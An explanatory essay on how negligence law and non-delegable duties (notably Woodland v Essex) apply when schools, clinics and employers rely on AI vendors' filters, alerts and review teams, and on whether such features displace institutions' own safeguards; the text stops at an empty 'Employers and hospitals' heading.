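# Duty of care and AI vendors' safety features in schools, clinics and workplaces

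## What a duty of care is and what AI vendors' safety features do

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to someone. Schools owe one to pupils, clinics to patients and employers to staff. All three now buy AI products, such as homework tutors, general chatbots and programs that scan pupils' accounts for signs of danger. Vendors build in safety features, such as filters that block harmful content, alerts to staff, and messages that direct a person in crisis to a helpline. These features may protect people whom nobody was protecting before, but they may also lead the institution to do less itself, with fewer adults watching and slower follow-up. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how often institutions do less as a result, and about who should pay when a feature fails and someone comes to harm.

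### Negligence, step by step

Most claims of this kind are for negligence, which is part of the law of torts (wrongful acts that cause harm). The injured person has to prove several elements, which courts count as anywhere from two to five, according to the UBC Wiki. The five-element version is the easiest to follow.

In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old types about self-harm into a homework chatbot that her school provides. It is noon on Tuesday, and the software emails the member of staff in charge of child protection. The girl injures herself on Wednesday, and nobody opens the email until Friday. To win a claim, her family must show that the school owed her a duty and fell below the standard of care, which is ordinarily what a reasonable school would have done. They would allege that the school breached its duty by leaving the alert unread for three days. They must also show damage, which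 here is her physical injury, and causation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that causation has two parts: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the school could reasonably have anticipated the harm. The claim could fail on the "but for" part, because the school is not liable for its carelessness if the girl would have hurt herself even after a prompt phone call home.

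People generally have no duty to protect one another, so American courts look for a special relationship that creates one. In *Phoenix Union High School District No. 210 v. Sinclair* (2025), Chief Justice Timmer explained for the Arizona Supreme Court that a school owes its students a duty because it has custody of them, opens its land to a large population and stands partly in the place of parents. The duty lasts only while the school fills those roles. A car had hit 14-year-old CJ Lucero as he crossed a busy road on his way to class, at a place where staff knew students crossed. The court still found no duty, because the danger arose on a city street before he had come back into the school's custody. It left room for a duty where a risk arises during the school day and the injury follows elsewhere, as when a tornado threatens students who are leaving for home. The case of the girl with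 the chatbot looks more like the tornado example than the road accident, though a court would have to decide that.

In *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court held that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. A student had stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry lab after administrators learned of his delusions.

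Clinics are held to a stricter standard. Doctors must match the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community, so a clinic that uses an AI product is judged by what competent clinicians do with its output. Employers may be liable in two ways. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential digest of American case law, lists employer and employee among the special relationships, according to Varsity Tutors' bar-exam guide. An employer may also have to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause to others in the course of their work, which could include harm from a clerk's careless reliance on a chatbot.

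In England, legislation and official guidance set out much of what schools must do. Schools and colleges must follow the Department for Education's guidance *Keeping children safe in education*, whose 2026 edition came into force on 1 September. Paragraph 171, which LGfL's *KCSIE 2026* reproduces, tells governing bodies to do "all that they reasonably can" to limit children's exposure to online risks from the school's IT system, and to make sure that someone reviews the filtering and monitoring at least once a year.

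### How the features work

A content classifier reads a message or an image and scores how likely it is to belong to a category such as self-harm or violence. Someone sets a threshold, and the product blocks the message, changes the reply or sends an alert when the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more real danger but also more harmless material. Blocking harmless material can keep students from useful resources. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports students' accounts of school filters that blocked JSTOR, a library of academic articles, and the Trevor Project, which runs a suicide-prevention line for LGBTQ young people. The vendor often chooses the categories. In 2023, Gaggle, a monitoring company, stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

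The Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards for schools in England, updated in January 2026, ask for filtering that adjusts to age, risk and special educational needs. The filtering should keep working throughout a long conversation and handle misspellings, images and several languages. The standards are mainly for suppliers and describe what a good product would do, so the product a school has bought may fall short of them. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), separate guidance for schools, says that no filter is 100% effective and that filters need good teaching and supervision alongside them.

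The simplest feature is a crisis message, which shows a helpline number or urges the user to talk to someone when the software detects signs of distress. The Department wants a tiered response, from gently pointing the student to support pages at the lowest level to alerting the school's safeguarding lead (the person in charge of child protection) at the highest. A helpline number helps only if the student uses it, and school staff won't learn of the distress from the software unless it also sends them an alert.

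Consumer products often have to guess a user's age to decide which safety rules apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. Accounts judged to belong to teenagers get tighter limits on violent, sexual and self-harm content. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the safer settings, and adults it has misjudged can prove their age with a selfie. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a product that uses the same estimates, has the protections on by default and is intended for use outside the classroom. The estimates can be wrong, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out, and parents who link their accounts still cannot read their child's chats.

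Alerts make staff responsible for responding to what a classifier flags. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring software to American schools. Typically, the school gives the company access to student accounts or devices, and the software scans what students write and search for. When it finds a match, it sends the student's name and the flagged content to an administrator. Ten of the 14 companies advertise AI flagging, and ten send alerts after hours. Two say they contact the police when they think it necessary. The researchers collected this marketing material in the first half of 2024, and it shows what vendors offer, not how well the products work.

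Twelve of those companies monitor students around the clock, wherever they are, even though the duty of care ends when students go home. A different rule may extend the duty to cover that monitoring. Someone who volunteers a service they had no obligation to provide must perform it with reasonable care, according to *Timmer*, a decision in CALI's casebook chapter *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*. *Timmer* cited an Arizona example in which a school district set up a marked crosswalk and so took on a duty to operate it carefully. A family's lawyer could argue that a district with round-the-clock monitoring has likewise taken on a duty of care over a search a student makes at 11 p.m. The argument is reasonable, but monitoring software is very different from a crosswalk.

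Some vendors have staff review what a classifier flags before an alert goes out. Six of the 14 monitoring companies advertise a human review team. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a review in unusual detail. An adult user names one person, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short notice with no transcript. The help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, limits the feature to personal accounts and excludes the Business, Enterprise and Edu versions. Students who have a trusted contact on a personal account therefore don't have that safeguard when they use a university's Edu account.

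Finally, administrator controls let the institution configure the other safety features. The Department's standards list different permission levels for different users, logs of every prompt and response, and time limits that a pupil cannot bypass but a teacher can override with a recorded reason. They also ask vendors to obtain and confirm the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product goes live. This is sensible, but the details can go out of date. If the lead changes jobs in July and nobody updates the address, the September alerts will go to a mailbox nobody reads, even though the software is working as designed.

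### Why a good filter still leaves work

A hypothetical school has 1,000 students, 10 of whom are at risk of serious harm. It buys software that detects 80% of the students at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The software flags 8 of the 10 students at risk and 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 students. Staff therefore receive about 58 alerts, of which about one in seven is correct, and no alert for the other 2 students at risk. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because far more students are not at risk than are, and the same would happen with almost any product that looks for something rare. At twenty minutes each, the alerts would take staff about nineteen hours.

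Moving the threshold trades one problem for another. The figures for the looser and stricter settings are invented too.

| Setting | At-risk students detected | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| As above | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 50 | 2 |
| Stricter | 60% | 1% | 6 | about 10 | 4 |

Good human reviewers at the vendor might throw out 40 of the 50 false alerts, which would save the school a great deal of time. But they cannot find the 2 missed students, because they see only what the classifier passes to them. OpenAI's reviewers likewise read a conversation only if an automated system has flagged it.

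Students the software does not flag are less likely to be at risk, which makes it tempting to rely on the absence of a flag. Before the school bought the software, any given student had a 1 in 100 chance of being at risk. Among the 942 or so students it does not flag, the chance is about 1 in 470. A busy counsellor could reasonably spend less time on that group. But if the school stops looking at them altogether, 2 of its 10 at-risk students lose whatever chance they had of an adult noticing.

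The 8 true alerts also change the school's legal position. Once staff have a message naming a student, the school will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A school that buys the software but lacks the staff to answer 58 alerts may be in a weaker position in court than before, even if its students are no less safe.

### Three meanings of "handing over"

Critics who complain that a school has handed its duty to a software company may mean any of three things. The school may have given the vendor a task, such as scanning messages or reviewing alerts overnight. It may have shifted the cost of failure by contract, for instance through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to pay for claims that third parties bring against the other. Or it may have withdrawn its own effort, so that adults now watch, check and ask less than they did. None of these ends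 the duty where the law makes it non-delegable, meaning that the institution is still responsible for it when a contractor does the work.

An institution can hand over a task, shift the cost of failure, or reduce its own effort without doing the other two. A district can pay a vendor to review alerts at night while keeping all its counsellors, so that it hands over only the task. A clinic can negotiate an indemnity from its supplier while its staff still check every AI-drafted note. A teacher who used to walk between the desks can stay at the front of the room because the filter is on, even though no contract asked for that and the vendor took over none of the supervision. People should worry most when a school hands over the task and reduces its own effort but still bears the same cost if something goes wrong.

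Contracts and purchasing records document tasks and costs. O'Daffer and colleagues could find monitoring companies by searching a database of public purchasing records, and documents online show that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, paid more than $162,000 for its Gaggle contract. But Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Mollenkamp that districts that do not read their contracts closely may not realise they are authorising companies to act for them and to pass student data to the police.

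Withdrawn effort seldom leaves such evidence, because often nobody decides to withdraw it. A counsellor who used to phone the families of quiet pupils sees no alerts on the dashboard and phones fewer of them. A head fills a vacant post a term late and can reasonably cite the budget. Staffing levels after the purchase also prove little on their own. Mollenkamp describes schools that turn to monitoring companies because they already have too few mental health staff, and such a school may have had no effort to withdraw. Only a count from before the purchase could distinguish the two cases, and a school has little reason to make one.

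England's new record-keeping rules cover part of a school's duty of care. SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), a summary from an online safety charity, notes that a named senior leader must now carry out the yearly review, and that schools must record their checks that filtering works on every connected device. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) records that respondents also worried about AI being used as a substitute for pastoral support. Filtering records would not show whether this was happening, so a school could test every laptop and file the results on time even if it had halved its counselling hours since the previous year.

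## Two views of what happens to an institution's own safeguards

A school that buys monitoring software may then cut its counselling hours, or it may find that it needs more. The displacement view holds that vendor safety features cause an institution's own safeguards to shrink. The addition view holds that the features protect people whom nobody was protecting, and that the institution's own safeguards hold steady or grow. Both views could be right, but about different institutions. Both sides argue mostly from how these effects would come about, because counts of safeguards from before a purchase are rare.

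### Why own safeguards might shrink

The simplest mechanism is financial, because monitoring software costs less than staff. Education Week (2019) reported that Grand Rapids, a Michigan district with 17,000 students, was paying Gaggle a little under $71,000 for the school year, or about $4 a student. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, signed a three-year contract in 2024 for $328,036, which the news investigation *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* put at roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. A board with a vacant counselling post can buy the software, tell parents that somebody is now watching the accounts, and leave the post vacant for another year. This can happen even if nobody on the board believes that software does a counsellor's job, because the vacancy may feel less urgent.

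Vendors know that districts are short of money. Gaggle tells districts that acting early protects "both your students and your budget". *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) reports the complaint that poorer schools are spending limited funds on AI while they are chronically short of staff. The complaint about priorities is fair, but it doesn't show that those schools cut staff because they bought AI.

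Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost of harm. Suppose a clinic could pay a part-time nurse $50,000 a year to check what its AI tool tells patients, and the checks would prevent an average of $80,000 a year in claims. The clinic should hire the nurse even if it cares only about money. Now suppose the vendor promises to pay half of any claim. The nurse would then save the clinic only $40,000 a year but still cost $50,000, so a clinic that considers only its own finances won't hire, and patients lose a check that was worth having. Real clinics also care about their patients and their reputations, which no indemnity covers. But a clinic that wrongly expects the vendor to pay will cut back just as much as one with a written promise.

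People may also take less responsibility when more of them share it. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. The design researcher Don Norman explained one of Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004): people check less thoroughly when they know others have checked before them and will check after them. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. One crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have done better, but the worry applies easily to schools. A teacher who notices that a girl has gone quiet may assume the software would have picked up anything serious, while the vendor's reviewer assumes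 the girl's teachers know her better.

Cheng (2005) turned the idea into a short formal model in *Redundancy and Reliability*. Every member of a team watches for the same error, and if all miss it, each suffers the same penalty. A member's extra effort matters only when everyone else misses the error, which happens less often in a bigger team. So they each work less as the team grows, and Cheng proves that each member's chance of missing an error always rises. The team as a whole may still miss fewer errors, depending on how quickly extra vigilance becomes burdensome.

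Software can also change how it feels to be in charge. *Don't blame me* (2026) discusses a person overseeing a drone. Blocking the most dangerous control options could make a crash less likely, but it would also weaken the link between the person's actions and any crash that still happens. A teacher whose class uses a filter that someone else configured is in a similar position.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it usually works. The worst failures of monitoring software are often invisible. Staff who follow up a false alarm find out that it was false, but they may never learn about a student the software missed. If they see mostly false alarms and none of the misses, they could easily come to distrust the alerts while assuming that students who aren't flagged are fine. Similarly, a doctor in a clinic who has found no mistakes in fifty AI-drafted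 notes will probably read the next one faster.

Research on self-driving cars gives this some support. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take back control. Respondents accepted overall that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over. These findings concern driving and intentions, so they may not apply to what teachers actually do. Still, a head teacher could sincerely accept responsibility for safeguarding and not look at the dashboard.

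The last mechanism is that an institution can point to the product as proof that "something was done". Sagan pointed out that after a disaster officials must visibly act, even when the causes are uncertain. District Administration, reporting on the RAND Corporation's analysis of software that predicts suicide risk, noted that using it can reassure parents and educators that school leaders are taking action. Schools have also long bought software to satisfy outsiders. According to Student Privacy Compass, most schools first adopted monitoring software to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that requires them to block obscene or harmful content.

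A headteacher can point to a signed contract at a parents' meeting more easily than to a counsellor's phone calls. Once parents feel reassured, the pressure for slower and more expensive measures eases. This is the most troubling of the mechanisms because a useless product would reassure parents just as well.

### Why own safeguards might hold or grow

A vendor's safety features can only displace safeguards that an institution already has. Getting Smart's *What is the Role of School Counselors in the Age of AI?* (2025) describes a Southern California middle school where its author taught for six years. The school had over 1,000 students and one counsellor, whose main job was attendance and discipline. The number of counsellors in American schools has grown, but most states still fall well short of the recommended ratios. In a school like that one, software that finds even a few students at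 risk is a gain, and there is very little counselling to cut.

Most monitoring companies also send alerts after hours, which make up about four-fifths of the week for a school open 35 hours. Hardly any district could afford to pay its own staff to read students' accounts overnight. If the danger looks imminent, Gaggle phones school officials directly, and in rare cases where nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the student. After-hours monitoring therefore doesn't replace work that a district's staff were already doing.

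Alerts also create work for schools. Gaggle (2021) told the US Senate that in one year it had alerted schools more than 235,000 times to students who seemed to be considering suicide or violence. That is an average of about 150 alerts for each of its roughly 1,500 client districts, or three a week. School staff have to decide how to respond to each alert, and they may later have to explain a decision to do nothing. Alerts may create new legal duties too. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) sets out an argument by Collins and her co-authors that flagging a student for self-harm amounts to perceiving a disability. If they are right, the school might owe that student privacy and anti-discrimination protections under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

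But that time is taken from other work, and the best evidence of the effect comes from policing. Chicago installed ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 12 of its 22 police districts. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) found that for emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatch became 22% slower, officers arrived 13% later and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. Their earlier draft (2024) estimated that the alerts took up about 75 hours of officers' time a day. The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty, and Topper and Ferrazares found little evidence that the system reduced gun violence.

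These results don't fully fit either view. The police did respond to the alerts, as supporters of the addition view would expect, but they became slower to respond to everyone else, though nobody had decided to cut that protection. A school counsellor who spends half the week on alerts likewise has less time for students who come for help on their own.

Buying a product can also prompt an institution's first formal review of its safeguards. In *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*, Herold (2021) reported the Future of Privacy Forum's advice that before adopting self-harm monitoring, schools should consult parents and decide what information the system collects, who can see it and how long they keep it. Amelia Vance, then the Forum's director of youth and education privacy, said that schools should not use such monitoring unless they already had robust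 mental health resources. A school that takes this advice has to check how many counsellors it has before it buys. Similarly, an employer that buys a chatbot for staff may have to write down for the first time who handles harassment reports.

Many purchases go through without such a review. The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) describes San Diego board members who reportedly did not know that their district had bought a tool that suggests grades for writing assignments. The Los Angeles district shelved an AI assistant in June 2024, after three months and nearly $3 million in spending, when the startup behind it laid off more than half its staff. Two years later, the district was still reviewing its AI policies. *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026) reports that the district has restricted students' use of these tools for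 the 2026–27 school year during the review.

Economics gives a deeper reason to expect addition. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models work in which the qualities of different tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole result. When machines take over some tasks, workers have more time for the rest. Noticing students in danger and giving them good help are tasks that multiply in this way. Suppose staff notice 4 of 10 students at risk, and counselling helps half of those they notice. Counselling that helped three-quarters would help one more student. If software raises the number noticed to 8, the same improvement would help two more. Better counselling is then worth twice as much, so a sensible school would buy more of it.

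The weak point is the assumption that workers keep any time the software saves. In Gans and Goldfarb's model they spend it on their remaining tasks, but a school's finance committee might take it back. Some evidence suggests that the human part matters. Education Week (2026) reported that in a risk assessment of AI mental health apps, those built for schools, which keep humans in the loop, did much better than those sold directly to consumers. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, called the school apps helpful but said that they "can't be the only part" of students' support.

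### How far own checks can fall

A hypothetical example helps show how much software can displace an institution's own checks without leaving it less safe. Suppose a school's own checks catch 70% of incidents, so 30% get through. It then buys software that catches 60%. If the software's misses are independent of the staff's, it also catches 60% of what the staff miss, so 12% get through (40% of 30%).

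If the staff relax and their own checks catch only 40% of incidents, they miss 60%, the software misses 40% of those, and 24% get through. That is twice as many as if the staff had kept up their effort, but still fewer than the 30% that got through before the purchase. The school is worse off than before only if its own checks catch less than 25%. At 25%, the software misses 40% of the remaining 75%, which is 30%.

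It is optimistic to assume that the software and the school's own checks fail independently. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that combining human and AI judgement helps when the two make different errors. Norman gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. A student who hides her distress from adults may well keep it off her school account too, so both layers would miss her. If the software catches only 30% of what the school's own checks miss, the break-even point rises from 25% to about 57%.

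| Own checks catch | Get through if software catches 60% of the rest | Get through if software catches 30% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 21% |
| 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 40% | 24% | 42% |
| 25% | 30% | about 53% |

Slow responses have the same effect as poor detection. If the software flags 60% of the problems staff miss, but staff act in time on only half of those alerts, the software effectively catches 30%. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warned that identifying students without providing other support will, at best, produce no results. Cutting staff can therefore weaken safeguards in two ways, because fewer people notice problems directly and fewer answer the alerts.

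The break-even point also depends on which checks the staff drop. The 57% figure holds if the software still catches only 30% of what they miss, even as they miss more. But software that catches 60% of all incidents and only 30% of those the staff miss must be catching about 73% of the ones they do catch. If they drop some of their checks at random, the software will catch most of the incidents those checks would have caught, and the break-even point is about 37%. A school that knew exactly which of its checks the software duplicated could safely cut even more, though it is hard to see how a school would know that.

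The result depends heavily on where the institution starts. If own checks caught only 20% of incidents before the purchase, 80% got through. Software that catches 30% of incidents would bring that down to 70% even if the staff stopped checking altogether. So the same product can be a safe bet for a school with one overworked counsellor and a real risk for a school with a good pastoral team. (The model leaves out false alarms and the loss of privacy, which could make it a bad purchase for either school.)

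Cheng's model gives a rough idea of how far staff might relax. Suppose one staff member works alongside software that always misses 40% of incidents. Because the software catches 60% of whatever she misses, catching one more incident herself does 60% less good than it used to. She eases off until the effort of catching one more has also fallen by 60%. If halving her miss rate would double that effort, the share of incidents she catches falls from 70% to 25%, and 30% of incidents get through, the same as before the software was introduced. If halving it would quadruple the effort, the share she catches falls only to about 53%, and 19% of incidents get through. If the effort would less than double, more incidents get through than before.

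Even a conscientious counsellor with other students to help would shift her time in this way, and some of that time would do good elsewhere.

Models like these are sensitive to their assumptions, as the argument over nuclear guards showed. Sagan illustrated shirking by supposing that a single guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 with each added guard, and protection never collapsed.

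Bunn also pointed out that guards who expect to be outgunned may run, while guards with enough colleagues may stand and fight. Likewise, a teacher with a vague worry may be more willing to call a student's home when an alert supports her concern. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that shared failures could make extra guards backfire and that shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation, Sagan's name for risk compensation, did not cause backfiring in the simulation. Bunn recommended measuring how guards perform against mock attackers instead of reasoning from first principles.

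### What each view predicts

Schools, clinics and employers could do the same, because the two views disagree about things that people can count.

| | If displacement is right | If addition is right |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Posts in counselling, supervision or checking fall, or stay vacant longer, than at similar institutions without the product | Posts hold steady or increase as alerts reveal unmet need |
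| Hours | Staff spend less time in total watching, checking and talking to people | Total time holds or rises, with more follow-up and some cover in evenings and at weekends |
| Testing | Staff test the product around the time of purchase, then rarely | The purchase brings a first formal review, and staff repeat it |
| Response times | Alerts wait longer as the novelty wears off, and so do concerns that people raise in person | Staff answer alerts promptly, and concerns raised in person wait no longer than before |

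A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a district in a budget crisis may lose counsellors whether or not it buys software. Chicago's staggered rollout allowed a better design, in which Topper and Ferrazares could compare police districts that had the technology with districts that didn't have it yet or never got it. If counselling hours fell by 10% at schools that bought monitoring software and by 8% at similar schools that didn't, only 2 percentage points of the fall would count as displacement. Even this assumes that hours in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. If a district bought software because its counselling grant was about to run out, that assumption would fail, and cuts caused by the loss of the grant would be wrongly attributed to the software.

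Staffing is the easiest item to count but probably the least informative, because people can keep their jobs and watch less closely. Response times to concerns raised outside the software would be more informative. If staff take longer to respond to those concerns but still answer alerts quickly, the alerts are crowding out other work, as they did in Chicago. If staff take longer to respond to both, they are probably leaving more to the software.

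Vendors' own figures can't settle the question. A Gaggle spokeswoman told Herold that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a year, a count based on districts' reports and on flagged content with a clear suicide plan. It doesn't show how many of those students a teacher, friend or parent would have reached anyway, or how many students the software missed.

Institutions would also need to measure how many incidents get through, since their own safeguards can weaken while people become safer. In the model, a school whose own checks went from catching 70% of incidents to catching 40% let through fewer incidents than before, provided the software's misses were independent of the school's. A school could estimate its own figures by agreeing a set of realistic test cases with its safeguarding lead, some typed into accounts and some raised with teachers in person. It would record how many led an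 adult to act and how long that took, and would have to run the first round before switching the software on.

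## The view that the duty stays with the institution

A third view is that a school remains responsible for its pupils whether monitoring software leads it to watch them more closely or less closely. It owed them a duty of care before it bought the product and still owes it afterwards, so it may be liable for a failure even if it was the vendor's staff who were careless. In England this view rests mainly on a case about a swimming lesson.

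### The swimming lesson

On 5 July 2000 a class from Whitmore Junior School in Essex went to a swimming pool in Basildon during school hours. A class teacher went with them. A specialist swimming teacher taught the group that included a ten-year-old girl, and a lifeguard watched. The girl got into difficulty, and someone found her "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury. Essex County Council was responsible for the school but employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard. It had a contract with Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services and supplied them both.

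Ordinarily, an organisation in England is liable for its own carelessness and, through vicarious liability, for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. It isn't liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it chose with reasonable care. For example, a family that hires a reputable removal firm isn't liable when the firm's driver hits a cyclist. Two courts rejected the girl's argument that the council's duty was non-delegable. According to the UKSC Blog, Lord Justice Tomlinson feared in the Court of Appeal that such a duty would have a "chilling effect" on education authorities, which might stop offering activities that their own staff and facilities couldn't provide.

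The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption asked whether the council had to take care only in what its own employees did, or whether it also had to make sure that anyone it brought in took care. On the facts the girl alleged, he held that it had to make sure. A school can give the work to someone else, but the duty remains its own. Leaving aside cases about dangerous operations and hazards on the highway, he found five features that such duties have in common:

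1. The injured person is a child, a patient or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the injured person in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect them.
3. The injured person has no control over how the defendant carries out that duty, whether through its own staff or through outsiders.
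4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the third party is exercising the defendant's custody or care, with the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption accepted that courts should be wary of imposing unreasonable costs on public services, but he thought this burden was fair. The law compels parents to entrust their children to a school. Parents usually know nothing about the school's contractors, and only the school can check whether a contractor is competent. Until fairly recently, schools' own staff did most of the work that contractors now do, and the authorities were vicariously liable for those staff, so the ruling added little to the authorities' past liability. Fee-paying schools already had the same responsibility under their contracts with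 parents.

Lord Sumption also set limits on this liability. A school isn't liable for careless bus drivers, zoos or theatres, because it gives them no control over the children, or for contractors who run trips in the holidays. Nor is it liable when its duty was only to arrange a service. He approved an earlier decision that a council wasn't liable for the negligence of a taxi firm it had hired to take children to school, because its duty was to arrange and pay for the transport, not to provide it.

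Lady Hale used three imaginary ten-year-olds to explain why the result was fair. Amelia attends an expensive private school, Belinda a council school with its own swimming staff, and Clara a small state-funded faith school that hires a contractor. Each is injured in a similarly careless swimming lesson. Without a non-delegable duty, Amelia could sue her school under its contract and Belinda could sue because the staff were employees, but Clara couldn't sue hers. The same reasoning applies to a school that stops paying a counsellor to read pupils' messages and pays a vendor's reviewers instead. If a reviewer carelessly ignores a pupil's message, that pupil is still as dependent on the school as she was when the counsellor read the messages.

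Lady Hale also answered the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who had argued in 1956 that only the person at fault should pay, since contractors are often richer than the people who hire them. She replied that large organisations now often outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Among AI vendors, OpenAI could pay a judgment far more easily than any school, but a family whose only claim was against a failing startup, like the one behind Los Angeles's AI assistant, might recover very little.

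The judges worked from the facts the girl alleged, without deciding who was to blame at the pool, and sent the case back to the High Court to find out what had happened.

### A chatbot in place of a swimming teacher

Suppose the 14-year-old in the earlier example types about self-harm into her school's homework chatbot at noon on Tuesday, but this time the software scores the message as harmless and emails nobody. She injures herself that evening. Her family sues the school and relies on *Woodland*.

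She is a child, so she is clearly vulnerable in the sense Lord Sumption meant. She was also in the school's care when she typed the message at noon. The family would have a harder case if she had typed it in her bedroom at 11 p.m., because Lord Sumption confined the liability to functions the school has taken on, generally in school hours and on school premises, or wherever else the school carries out its educational work. Setting homework on a chatbot arguably extends that work into the evening, but a late-night conversation about her feelings is further from anything the school asked her to do.

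She and her parents also had no say in the choice of product. That would be different if she had used a personal ChatGPT account on her own phone, because the school would then have delegated nothing.

Delegation is the hard part of the argument. Software isn't a legal person, so the only possible delegate is the vendor, which may have done no more than sell the school a tool. Nobody thinks that a school delegates its teaching to the publisher of a textbook. The swimming teacher stood beside the pool and told the girl what to do, whereas the vendor's employees may never learn that this pupil exists. But a chatbot that answers her questions while the teacher helps someone else is doing some of the teaching, and a filter that limits what she can read exercises some control over her. The family's case is strongest if the vendor's own staff review flagged messages, because then people outside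 the school are watching its pupils on its behalf.

The school's lawyer would rely on the taxi case. England's guidance tells governors to ensure that their school has appropriate filtering and monitoring "systems in place", which sounds like a duty to arrange them. The family's lawyer would reply that supervising pupils in lessons is the school's own job whatever methods it uses, including software. The family has the stronger argument about software that pupils use in class, but the school probably has the stronger one about software that scans their accounts on a Sunday.

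The family must then prove negligence, and the missed message alone doesn't prove it, because software that works as designed still misses some of the students at risk. A lifeguard who fails to notice a child in trouble a few metres away has probably been careless, but a classifier can miss an oblique sentence even after thorough testing. The family would need to show that the vendor did something a reasonable vendor wouldn't have done. For example, it might have released an update without testing it on messages about self-harm, ignored other schools' complaints that the software missed slang, or employed a reviewer who dismissed an explicit plan.

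*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that gives its view of how existing law applies to new technology. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports their view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. But a court may read the injured person's evidence generously if the developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded. A vendor that deletes its conversation logs after a week might therefore weaken both its own defence and the school's.

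The taskforce may go further than the UK Supreme Court did. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that an organisation with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had to protect against, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI. That follows from *Woodland* if the vendor was careless. If nobody was careless, a court would have to go beyond *Woodland*, for instance by asking whether the chatbot's response would have been careless from a human in the same job. The taskforce's statement isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

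A school that was itself careless can be liable without any of this law, for example if it bought the chatbot without checking that alerts worked, or if a teacher saw the girl crying and did nothing. *Woodland* matters most where the school was careful and the vendor wasn't. In the table, the carelessness is assumed to have caused the injury.

| | Vendor was careful | Vendor was careless |
|---|---|---|
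| School was careful | The school owes nothing | The school pays if all five features are present, and can then pursue the vendor |
| School was careless | The school pays | The school pays and can ask the vendor to share the cost |

Claims about what a chatbot tells people are simpler, because the institution is speaking through it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The case concerned a few hundred dollars, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but English lawyers agree with the principle. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the taskforce's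 view that businesses can't avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. A school whose chatbot recommends a counselling service that closed last year would struggle to blame the chatbot.

### Employers and hospitals

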